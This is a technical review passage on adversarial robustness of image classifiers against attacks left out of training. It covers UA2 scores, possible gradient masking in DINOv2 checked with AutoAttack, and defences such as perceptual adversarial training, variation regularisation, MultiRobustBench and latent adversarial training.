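| Parameters | V1: clean accuracy (%) | V1: UA2 | V2: clean accuracy (%) | V2: UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
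| 89 million | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

V2 adds at most 1.5 points of clean accuracy but 4.7 to 8.5 points of UA2. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the pretraining and how much from the new layer.

Larger networks also do better, up to a point. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is more than three times the size of the largest network in the table, but its UA2 is 17.7, slightly lower than the 19.1 of the 198-million-parameter version. (The main text gives the huge network 19.1, which appears to be the smaller one's score.) Extra labelled images barely raised UA2. Also training ConvNeXt-V2-large on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes, added 1.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.1 points of UA2.

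Scaling up adversarial training may improve robustness more than scaling up ordinary training. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a billion-parameter network, trained on a billion images, that reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a strong set of L∞ attacks. The best L∞-trained networks in the suite's table reach 57% to 58% against plain PGD. It is unclear whether UA2 would rise along with L∞ accuracy at that scale, since the two moved in opposite directions under heavy L∞ training in 2020.

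Data augmentation has smaller effects. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. MoEx swaps the average and spread of one image's internal features with those of another. Each brings ResNet-50's UA2 to about 6. CutMix improves accuracy mainly on Elastic (4.4% to 17.9%), Wood (6.3% to 15.5%) and Pixel (0.3% to 6.7%). Its accuracy against JPEG is only 0.2%.

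The researchers also claim that augmentation improves unforeseen robustness even where it lowers clean accuracy. Their example combines AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. The combination has a clean accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1%, and a UA2 of 1.8. The augmentation table gives the ordinary model a UA2 of 1.0, but the main table gives 1.6, which matches the average of the model's eight accuracies. The improvement is therefore 0.2 points, too small to support the claim.

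### Comparison with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C measures accuracy on random corruptions, and its usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each kind of corruption *c*, a tester adds up the network's error rates *E* over the five severity levels *s*, and divides by the sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

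The mCE is a model's average error over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better. Kang and colleagues compared the mCE with UA2 and with a version of UA2 in which the attacks keep their random starting parameters.

| ResNet-50 trained with | mCE (lower is better) | Average accuracy under unoptimised attacks (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
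| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L2 attacks, ε = 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The networks rank in much the same order on the unoptimised attacks as on ImageNet-C. Optimising the attacks largely reverses that order, and the two networks with the worst mCE have the highest UA2. The rank correlation with mCE is 0.89 for the unoptimised attacks and −0.66 for UA2, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. A low mCE counts as a good rank. According to the table's printed caption, ImageNet-C performance correlates with performance on the optimised attacks. This is presumably a slip, because it is inconsistent with both the numbers and the paper's main text.

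The sample is only six networks of a single design, and the negative correlation comes entirely from the two Lp-trained ones. The other four show only that augmentation helps a little on both measures. Mixup has the highest UA2 and the worst mCE of the three augmentations.

Lp-trained networks do poorly on random distortions largely because they classify even clean images much less accurately. Under unoptimised attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, the L∞-trained one 74% and the L2-trained one 77%. So the Lp-trained networks are no more sensitive than the ordinary one to random snow, warping or clutter at the medium sizes. A developer who expects bad weather and poor cameras but no attackers is still better off with the more accurate ordinary or augmented network.

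### Is DINOv2's score real?

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Its ViT-large has the highest UA2 that Kang and colleagues report, 27.7, and an apparent accuracy of 15.3% against L∞ attacks, although it had no adversarial training. One table in the paper instead gives a UA2 of 27.2 and an L∞ accuracy of 27.7. That table seems to have misprinted UA2 and also put it in the L∞ column, since the eight accuracies behind UA2 average 27.7 and the separate L∞ tests confirm 15.3%.

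The researchers doubted the L∞ result enough to test it with two parts of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) because many published defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy in all but one of the 49 cases they tried, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

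AutoAttack's main component is Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, while Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. One version uses the same cross-entropy loss as most PGD attacks, and a targeted version uses a different loss and tries several wrong labels in turn.

The loss matters because cross-entropy can leave the attacker without a gradient. Suppose a network gives the correct label a raw score 20 higher than its nearest rival, with all the others far below. Its probability for the correct label then differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD has nothing to follow, even if a small change to the image would have fooled the network. The alternative, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this by working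 with the raw scores *z*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here *z* with the subscript *y* is the correct label's score, and π₁ and π₃ are the labels with the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 30, 10 and 5 and the correct label has the highest, the ratio is −20/25, or −0.8. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the ratio at −0.8, so it doesn't flatten when the model is extremely confident. The attack succeeds when the ratio turns positive. The targeted version uses a variant of this formula.

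The table shows what happened on ImageNet.

| L∞ limit | ResNet-50 (L∞, 8/255): PGD | ResNet-50: both Auto-PGD versions | DINOv2 ViT-large: PGD | DINOv2: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | DINOv2: both Auto-PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

PGD overstated the accuracy of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 by 3 to 6 points, and DINOv2 lost all of its apparent robustness under stronger attacks. Most of the drop came from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so on ImageNet the step sizes probably mattered more than the loss. On ImageNet-100, DINOv2 had 37.7% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 8/255, more than twice the 15.7% of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 14.5%, and only the targeted version reduced it to 0.

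The PGD results alone gave reason to doubt DINOv2's robustness. Quadrupling the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 halved the accuracy of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. A real defence should fail completely once the attacker can change the image enough. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a ResNet-20 that kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with a limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. The cause there was also gradient masking with the cross-entropy loss.

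Other large pretrained models behave the same way. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, averages 17.38% accuracy across several datasets under a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255, according to *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024). AutoAttack reduces this average to 1.74%.

The suite's eight core attacks also rely on PGD, and Kang and colleagues reran only the L∞ attack with the stronger method. DINOv2's UA2 may therefore be inflated, and its per-attack results are weak evidence that it is. The network has 14.3% accuracy against JPEG and 14.2% against Snow, about the same as its 14.4% to 16.7% under L∞ PGD, so PGD may be getting no useful gradient on roughly one image in seven, whatever the distortion. As an illustration, if that were true of all eight attacks and a better optimiser fooled the network on all those images,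 its UA2 would fall to about 13.5, below the 15.2 of an ordinary Swin-base. The network's accuracy is much higher against Kaleidoscope (46.2%) and Elastic (42.6%). Some of that resistance is probably genuine, but PGD could also be falling short on those images.

DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points, so a much smaller correction would make an Lp-trained network the best in the paper's main table. The broader claim that networks can do well on UA2 without resisting L∞ attacks would still hold, because ConvNeXt-V2-large has a UA2 of 19.2 and PGD already reduces its L∞ accuracy to zero.

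There is less reason to suspect gradient masking in other networks. When a network masks its gradients, attacks transferred from another network sometimes beat direct attacks. In the paper's transfer experiment, transferred attacks never beat direct ones on any of the four networks tested, which did not include DINOv2. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny averaged 12.2% accuracy under direct attack and at least 65.3% under attacks optimised against the other three.

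Studies of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, are no more encouraging about robustness to white-box attacks. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) tested vision transformers on 3,000 ImageNet images and found no significant difference in robustness between DINO's training and ordinary training with labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, with ordinary training, mostly on ResNet-50. Average accuracy over its attacks was 34.2% for DINO, 34.5% for ordinary training and 40.5% for MoCoV3, the best method. DINO reached 45.2% with a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50.

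These averages are hard to compare with the suite's scores. Çağatan and colleagues average over many attacks, including universal ones that apply the same change to every image, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 34.5% in their study but 0.0% under PGD at 4/255 in the other. They used none of the suite's distortions, and they covered DINO but not DINOv2.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several qualities, deliberately measures adversarial robustness with weaker attacks, PGD and a one-step attack, because AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Weaker attacks spread out the networks' scores, but the differences can reflect how well each network's gradients suit the attack, as with DINOv2.

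Rerunning the core attacks on DINOv2 with Auto-PGD would not require new distortions. Auto-PGD needs a gradient and a simple limit, and the suite's parameters δ have L∞ or L2 limits, which make the projection easy. The targeted version takes a lot of compute because it repeats the search for each wrong label, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe an untargeted version that takes less compute and is almost as effective. It starts with cross-entropy and switches to the difference of logits ratio. A tester could first compare DINOv2's accuracy at the suite's low and high distortion sizes. If accuracy barely falls between the two sizes for an attack, the PGD result for that attack is as suspect as the L∞ one.

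## Defences tested on held-out distortions, 2020 to 2026

The protection that Lp training gives against snow or warping is a side effect. From 2020 onwards, several groups designed defences against attacks not used in training. They mostly chose their own attacks and averaging methods, so their published figures are hard to compare, but Kang and colleagues later ran four of these defences on the 2023 suite.

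### Training against a perceptual distance

An Lp limit is a poor measure of how visible a change is. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large Lp distance even though people barely notice the change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) consider an ideal attacker who can make any change that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set of changes, so they approximate it with LPIPS, which compares two images using the inner activations of a neural network.

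1. Run an image through the network and record the activations of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long list φ(*x*).
4. Take the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of the two images, *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ‖φ(*x*₁) − φ(*x*₂)‖₂.

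Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If an attack changes the activations to 4 and 3, the scaled values become 0.8 and 0.6, about 0.28 away from the original. If it doubles them to 6 and 8, the scaled values stay at 0.6 and 0.8 and the distance is zero. The distance therefore depends only on the ratio between the channels.

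Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with a limit ε on this distance in place of the Lp limit. Finding the worst image within the limit is harder than in an Lp attack, because there is no simple way to project back onto the allowed set. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the attacker leave the set and charge a penalty for it:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \Big[\max_{i\ne y}z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\Big]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

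The bracketed term is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the classifier errs. If the limit is 0.5, the image is at distance 0.7 and λ is 10, the penalty is 2, so exceeding the limit helps the attack only if it raises the bracketed term by more than 2. The full attack searches for a good λ and ends by moving the image back inside the limit. The training version skips both steps, which makes PAT nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training but lets some training images exceed the limit.

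To check that LPIPS matches human judgement, the team showed people an original and an attacked photograph for a second each, with a short blank screen between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance when the measuring network was AlexNet. The human study for the 2023 suite instead asked people what a picture showed.

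On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks against L∞ and L2 attacks, the JPEG attack from the 2020 suite, the warping attack of Xiao and colleagues, and a colour-shifting attack. PAT computed the LPIPS distance during training with either the classifier itself or a separate AlexNet.

| Accuracy (%) of networks trained on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five at once |
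|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, measured by itself | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, measured by AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The last column counts only images that withstand every attack. PAT trains on none of the five attacks, yet more than doubles the L2-trained network's figure in that column. The whole gain comes from warping and recolouring. Against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, the PAT networks do as well as the L2-trained one or slightly worse.

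In the 2023 suite, an L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored an oddly low 6.9% against JPEG. The JPEG column here shows a similarly low score, 10.8%, for a ResNet-50 that a different team trained on L∞ attacks. This makes it more likely that the 6.9% reflects something about ResNet-50 rather than a faulty run.

On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet kept 27.8% accuracy when the attacker could choose among four attacks, compared with 1.0% for L∞ training, but its clean accuracy was lower (71.6% versus 86.8%). A network trained on all four attacks with the "max" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh reached 21.4%, so PAT did better without having seen the test attacks, in a quarter of the training time. Against warping, PAT had 64.5% accuracy, higher than the 53.9% of the network trained on warping. This matters for scores such as mUAR, which treat the accuracy of a network trained on the test attack as the standard for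 a good result.

PAT networks still fail against the full perceptual attack that inspired them, which cut the best network's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. PAT also covers only changes that people don't notice, and Laidlaw and colleagues place visible patches outside their threat model. Most of the suites' distortions are as visible as a patch, so there is no direct reason to expect PAT to resist fog or coloured polygons.

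### Variation regularisation and its bound

PAT came without an account of when robustness to one set of changes should extend to another, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) supplied in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered images that the developer trains on, and *T*(*x*) a larger set containing *S*(*x*), from which the real attacker chooses. For either set, the adversarial risk *L* is the average loss on the worst image in that set. The developer can measure the risk for *S* and wants to know how much higher the risk for *T* could be.

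They split the classifier into a feature extractor *h*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top part *g*, which turns that list into label scores. The variation of *h* over a set *N* is the largest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over photographs:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Their bound is then

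$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

where σ caps how fast the output of *g* can change as the features change, and ρ caps how fast the loss can change as that output changes. The reasoning is short. Take the worst image in *T* and any image in *S*. Both belong to *T*, so their features differ by at most the largest distance in *T*. The scores then differ by at most σ times that distance, and the losses by at most ρ times as much again. Averaging over photographs gives the bound.

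A developer can't compute the right-hand side, because *T* is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function *s* that grows with its input and satisfies *s*(0) = 0 and *s*(𝒱(*h*, *S*)) ≥ 𝒱(*h*, *T*). Under this assumption, features that barely move under the training attack can't move far under the unknown one. The gap is then at most ρσ*s*(𝒱(*h*, *S*)), and the developer can lower this bound by keeping the features steady under the known attack.

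The method depends on an expansion function, which bounds the variation over *T* given the variation over *S*. No such function exists if *S* contains only the original image, as in ordinary training, because the variation over *S* is then always zero while the variation over *T* can be anything. For linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others, Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line expansion function exists between any two Lp limits. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation of 315 saved ResNet-18 networks per training attack and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This result covers only L∞ and L2 attacks, and there is no comparable result for snow or polygons.

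The bound can also be too loose to help. In the main experiments of Dai and colleagues, *h* is the whole network and *g* is the identity function, so σ is 1, and for the usual cross-entropy loss ρ is about 1.41. Suppose the variation over *S* is 0.5 and *s* triples it. The loss may then rise by as much as 1.41 × 1.5, or about 2.1. Random guessing among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so this guarantee would hardly rule out a classifier that does no better than chance. They concede that their bounds may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

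The training method that follows from the bound, variation regularisation, adds one term to adversarial training:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

To compute the second term, PGD searches for two altered copies of the same photograph whose features are as far apart as it can make them. Training then updates the network to bring those features together. The extra search slows training.

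On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks of size 0.5 had 0.8% accuracy when the attacker could also warp the image. Adding an extra term to the training loss raised this to 34.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 85.2%. For L∞ training at 8/255, the term raised accuracy against warping from 4.4% to 18.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. Accuracy against the training attack hardly changed in either case.

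Combining the regularisation term with PAT worked best. With an LPIPS limit of 0.5, PAT alone had a clean accuracy of 86.6%, but only 2.1% when the attacker could choose among L∞, L2, warping and recolouring. Adding the term raised accuracy against this choice of attacks to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 85.1%. PAT alone reached a similar 27.8% only when the LPIPS limit was doubled to 1.0, which lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%. At the doubled limit, adding the term raised accuracy against the choice of attacks by only one percentage point, but raised accuracy against the full perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

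### MultiRobustBench and the worst case

By 2023, each of these papers had its own test. Dai and colleagues built *MultiRobustBench* to compare the defences side by side on CIFAR-10. They combined 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Three of the attack types come from the 2019 release of Kang and colleagues: elastic warping, JPEG with an L∞ limit, and JPEG with an L1 limit. The other six are L1, L2 and L∞ noise, the warping attack of Xiao and colleagues, recolouring, and the LPIPS attacks.

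The specialist networks used to compute the competitiveness ratio are ResNet-18s. The best average ratio was 67.8, for a network trained with Meta Noise Generation. In this method, a second network, the generator, learns how to alter the training images so that the classifier becomes robust to L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. The top entry also used extra training images. Without them, the same method scored 63.5, less than an L2-trained network with a million synthetic images (65.4).

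In the worst case over all 180 combinations of attack type and strength, the best model, PAT with variation regularisation, had a ratio of 3.3. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, the model labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under at least one attack, well below the 10% expected from random guessing. The other 15 models scored lower. Plain PAT scored 3.0, and a method that keeps a network's activation patterns stable without adversarial training scored 2.5.

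The models with the best worst-case results ranked fourth to sixth on average and had the lowest clean accuracies in the benchmark. Attacks that move the contents of the picture were generally the hardest. The highest average against elastic warping was 38.5, achieved by an L∞-trained network that ranked seventh overall.

Dai and colleagues also trained their own PAT networks to see what affects the scores. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, solely because of elastic warping. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally beat ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which suggests that larger networks overfit to the attack they train on. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average to 69.1 but barely changed the worst case. The team calls 69.1 the highest average so far, although they measured it with weaker L∞ and L2 attacks than the leaderboard uses and had said the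 two sets of scores weren't directly comparable.

The second reported measure, the stability constant, describes how abruptly a model's accuracy drops when the attack changes slightly. It is the largest ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in difficulty across pairs of attacks of nearly equal difficulty, one of them known to the developer. The regularised PAT network had a constant of 4,947 and the network with stable activation patterns had 1.75. Constants in the thousands are hard to interpret, because a tiny difference in difficulty can produce them. For example, accuracies of 60% and 10% on two attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.01 points give a constant of 5,000.

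### Four defences on the 2023 suite

Later in 2023, Kang and colleagues scored several of these methods with UA2, the average accuracy over their eight core attacks. Their fourth method was their own combination of L∞ training and PixMix, which augments training data by blending photographs with intricate pictures such as fractals. The L∞ training used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack.

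| Images | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
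| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |

PAT's lead over L2 training is 1.2 points here, down from 20 points when the attacker could choose among the five attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because an average over attacks includes L2 training's good results on some of them, whereas an attacker who can choose is able to exploit its weakness against warping. The L2-trained network was also trained more heavily this time, and most of the suite's distortions are visible, which PAT doesn't cover. PAT's clean accuracy is also higher than the L2-trained network's, by 3.4 points.

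Variation regularisation raises PAT's UA2 by 3.3 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 5.6 points. On those figures, the regularised network labels more images correctly than plain PAT only if attackers alter more than about 63% of the images. Dai and colleagues had found almost no loss of clean accuracy when they added the term to PAT on CIFAR-10, so the loss seems to depend on the images or the settings.

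PixMix is the only addition in the table that raises both clean accuracy and UA2. L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix beats plain L∞ training at 8/255 by seven points of clean accuracy and nearly four of UA2. PixMix without adversarial training had a UA2 of 15.0, but on a much smaller network, so the effects of PixMix and adversarial training can't be separated cleanly. PixMix overlays fractals on photographs, which resembles what several core attacks do, particularly Wood and Kaleidoscope. It doesn't use the attacks and follows the suite's rule, but the gain might be smaller on distortions that don't involve overlays. A breakdown by attack would show whether it is.

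The figure for Meta Noise Generation needs the most care because the 2023 paper uses two baselines. The main text gives the gain over the doubtful L2 baseline of 21.4, while the appendix gives the gain over the L∞-trained network at 39.8, which is 11.3 points.

Even 11.3 points may overstate how much Meta Noise Generation helps. The network that scored 51.1 was probably trained on extra images, because its clean accuracy of 88.9% matches the *MultiRobustBench* entry that used them (88.87%) and not the one that didn't (81.45%). Extra data alone can produce a similar score, since plain L∞ training with 50 million generated images reached 51.5. Meta Noise Generation may still help, but this comparison can't show by how much.

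The network would not have qualified for the 2020 suite, because its training includes L1 attacks, which that suite held out. The 2023 suite dropped L1 from the score, so the network became eligible.

### Attacks on hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the training attack from the image to the inside of the network. Split the network into a lower part *f*, which turns the image into activations, and an upper part *g*, which turns these into label scores. Latent adversarial training solves

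$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in applying the change δ to the network's activations instead of the input pixels. This may help because a failure that is hard to trigger by changing pixels may be easier to trigger by changing activations, which are closer to the concepts the network uses. The attacker can also reach activations that no real image would produce. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because unknown attacks may also produce unusual activations. They clip each change to the range of activations in the current batch so that it stays meaningful.

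Latent training complements variation regularisation. In the bound of Dai and colleagues, the loss under an unknown attack depends on how far the attack can move the features and how sensitive the upper part of the network is to that movement. Variation regularisation reduces the movement, and latent training mainly reduces the sensitivity.

For the image experiments, the team first trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet data they had poisoned with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong label. They then trained it for one more epoch on clean data in one of three ways: with Lp attacks on the image, with attacks on the last layer of activations before the final averaging, or with random changes to the same activations. They measured accuracy against 18 attacks from the 2023 suite's code, leaving out the two ordinary Lp attacks. They tested trojan removal separately.

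*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* does not report UA2. It plots clean accuracy against accuracy under the 18 attacks for many training runs and examines the Pareto frontier, the networks that no other network beats on both measures. Every network on the frontier had latent training. Latent training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than training with attacks on the image did.

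Most of the networks trained on Lp image attacks became less robust to the 18 distortions, whereas Kang and colleagues found that Lp training raises UA2 on the same architecture. Casper and colleagues say the results don't conflict, because some of their own Lp-trained networks did improve. The set-ups also differ a good deal. One epoch of extra training is very little for adversarial training, and the network may have lost clean accuracy before it gained much robustness.

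The evidence for latent training has a weakness that the suite's rules were meant to prevent. Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and kept the one with high clean and robust performance. If "robust" there means accuracy against the held-out distortions, they chose the layer using information that a real developer wouldn't have. Drawing a frontier has a similar effect, since it selects the best networks by their results on the test attacks. They say that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know of no principled way to set the size of the attack, so a developer without access to the test attacks might do considerably worse.

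### Learning new attacks as they appear

Continual robust training lets a developer update a defence over time instead of fixing it once. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, the developer trains a network on one attack and fine-tunes it whenever a new one becomes known. Because fine-tuning tends to erase earlier robustness, the method adds a regularisation term that limits how far an attack can move the network's output scores. This is similar to variation regularisation.

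Some of its results are for networks trained on a single distortion from the 2023 suite, and these show the regularisation term's effect on unseen attacks. A network trained on Kaleidoscope without regularisation had 88.1% clean accuracy, 84.9% accuracy against Kaleidoscope and an average of 34.6% over twelve attacks. With a regularisation strength of 0.5, the average rose to 43.3%, but accuracy against Kaleidoscope fell to 65.0% and clean accuracy to 72.0%. The twelve attacks include Kaleidoscope, and the average over the other eleven rose by about 11 points.

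Training on Glitch gave a better trade-off. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.5 lifted the average from 46.3% to 50.7%, while clean accuracy (about 87%) and accuracy against Glitch (about 83%) each changed by less than half a percentage point. But the network with the 50.7% average had only 13.7% accuracy against one of the twelve attacks and 15.0% against another.

### How widely the suites are used

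Researchers have taken up the attacks much more readily than the scores.

| Year | Work | Attacks from the suites | How the work summarises results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Laidlaw and colleagues | JPEG | Share of images that withstand every attack, and mean over attacks not used in training |
| 2022 | Dai and colleagues | JPEG and Elastic, in additional tests | Share of images that withstand every attack |
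| 2023 | Dai and colleagues, *MultiRobustBench* | Elastic and two JPEG attacks | Competitiveness ratio, average and worst case |
| 2024 | Casper and colleagues | 18 attacks of the 2023 suite | Area under the Pareto frontier |
| 2025 | *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* | Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope, among others | Mean over twelve attacks |

None of the five builds its main results on mUAR or UA2. *MultiRobustBench* cites mUAR as an example of the custom metrics that make defences hard to compare, although mUAR was meant to solve that problem. Until 2023, researchers borrowed the JPEG and Elastic attacks from the 2020 suite, but not the fog, snow and Gabor noise that set it apart from Lp testing. One practical reason is that the suite had no settings for those three on CIFAR-10, the data set that most of these researchers used. The 2023 suite added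 those settings, and the two later works in the table use a much wider selection of attacks.

Computing time is another obstacle. *MultiRobustBench* omits ImageNet because its 180 attacks would have taken too long to run on large networks and large images. Latent adversarial training is the only defence in the table that its developers tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Researchers also disagree about what "unforeseen" means. Dai and colleagues (2022) require the unknown attacker's set of changes to contain the developer's. An L∞ attack of size 12/255 is therefore unforeseen for a network trained at 8/255, and they use this test. They also mention defences that refuse to classify suspicious images and that count larger Lp attacks among their harder tests. Such attacks go beyond the L∞ limit used in training, but only by extending it or switching to a related norm. By the standard of Kang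 and colleagues, who held out snow and warping, they are similar to the training attack.

Dai and colleagues raise the opposite objection to PAT, that its training attack was the strongest in its test and already contained a large portion of the others. Measurements by Laidlaw and colleagues support this, since nearly every image that L2 noise or warping could cause to be misclassified was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. On this view, PAT's good results show the value of training on a broad set of changes more than an ability to resist unfamiliar ones.
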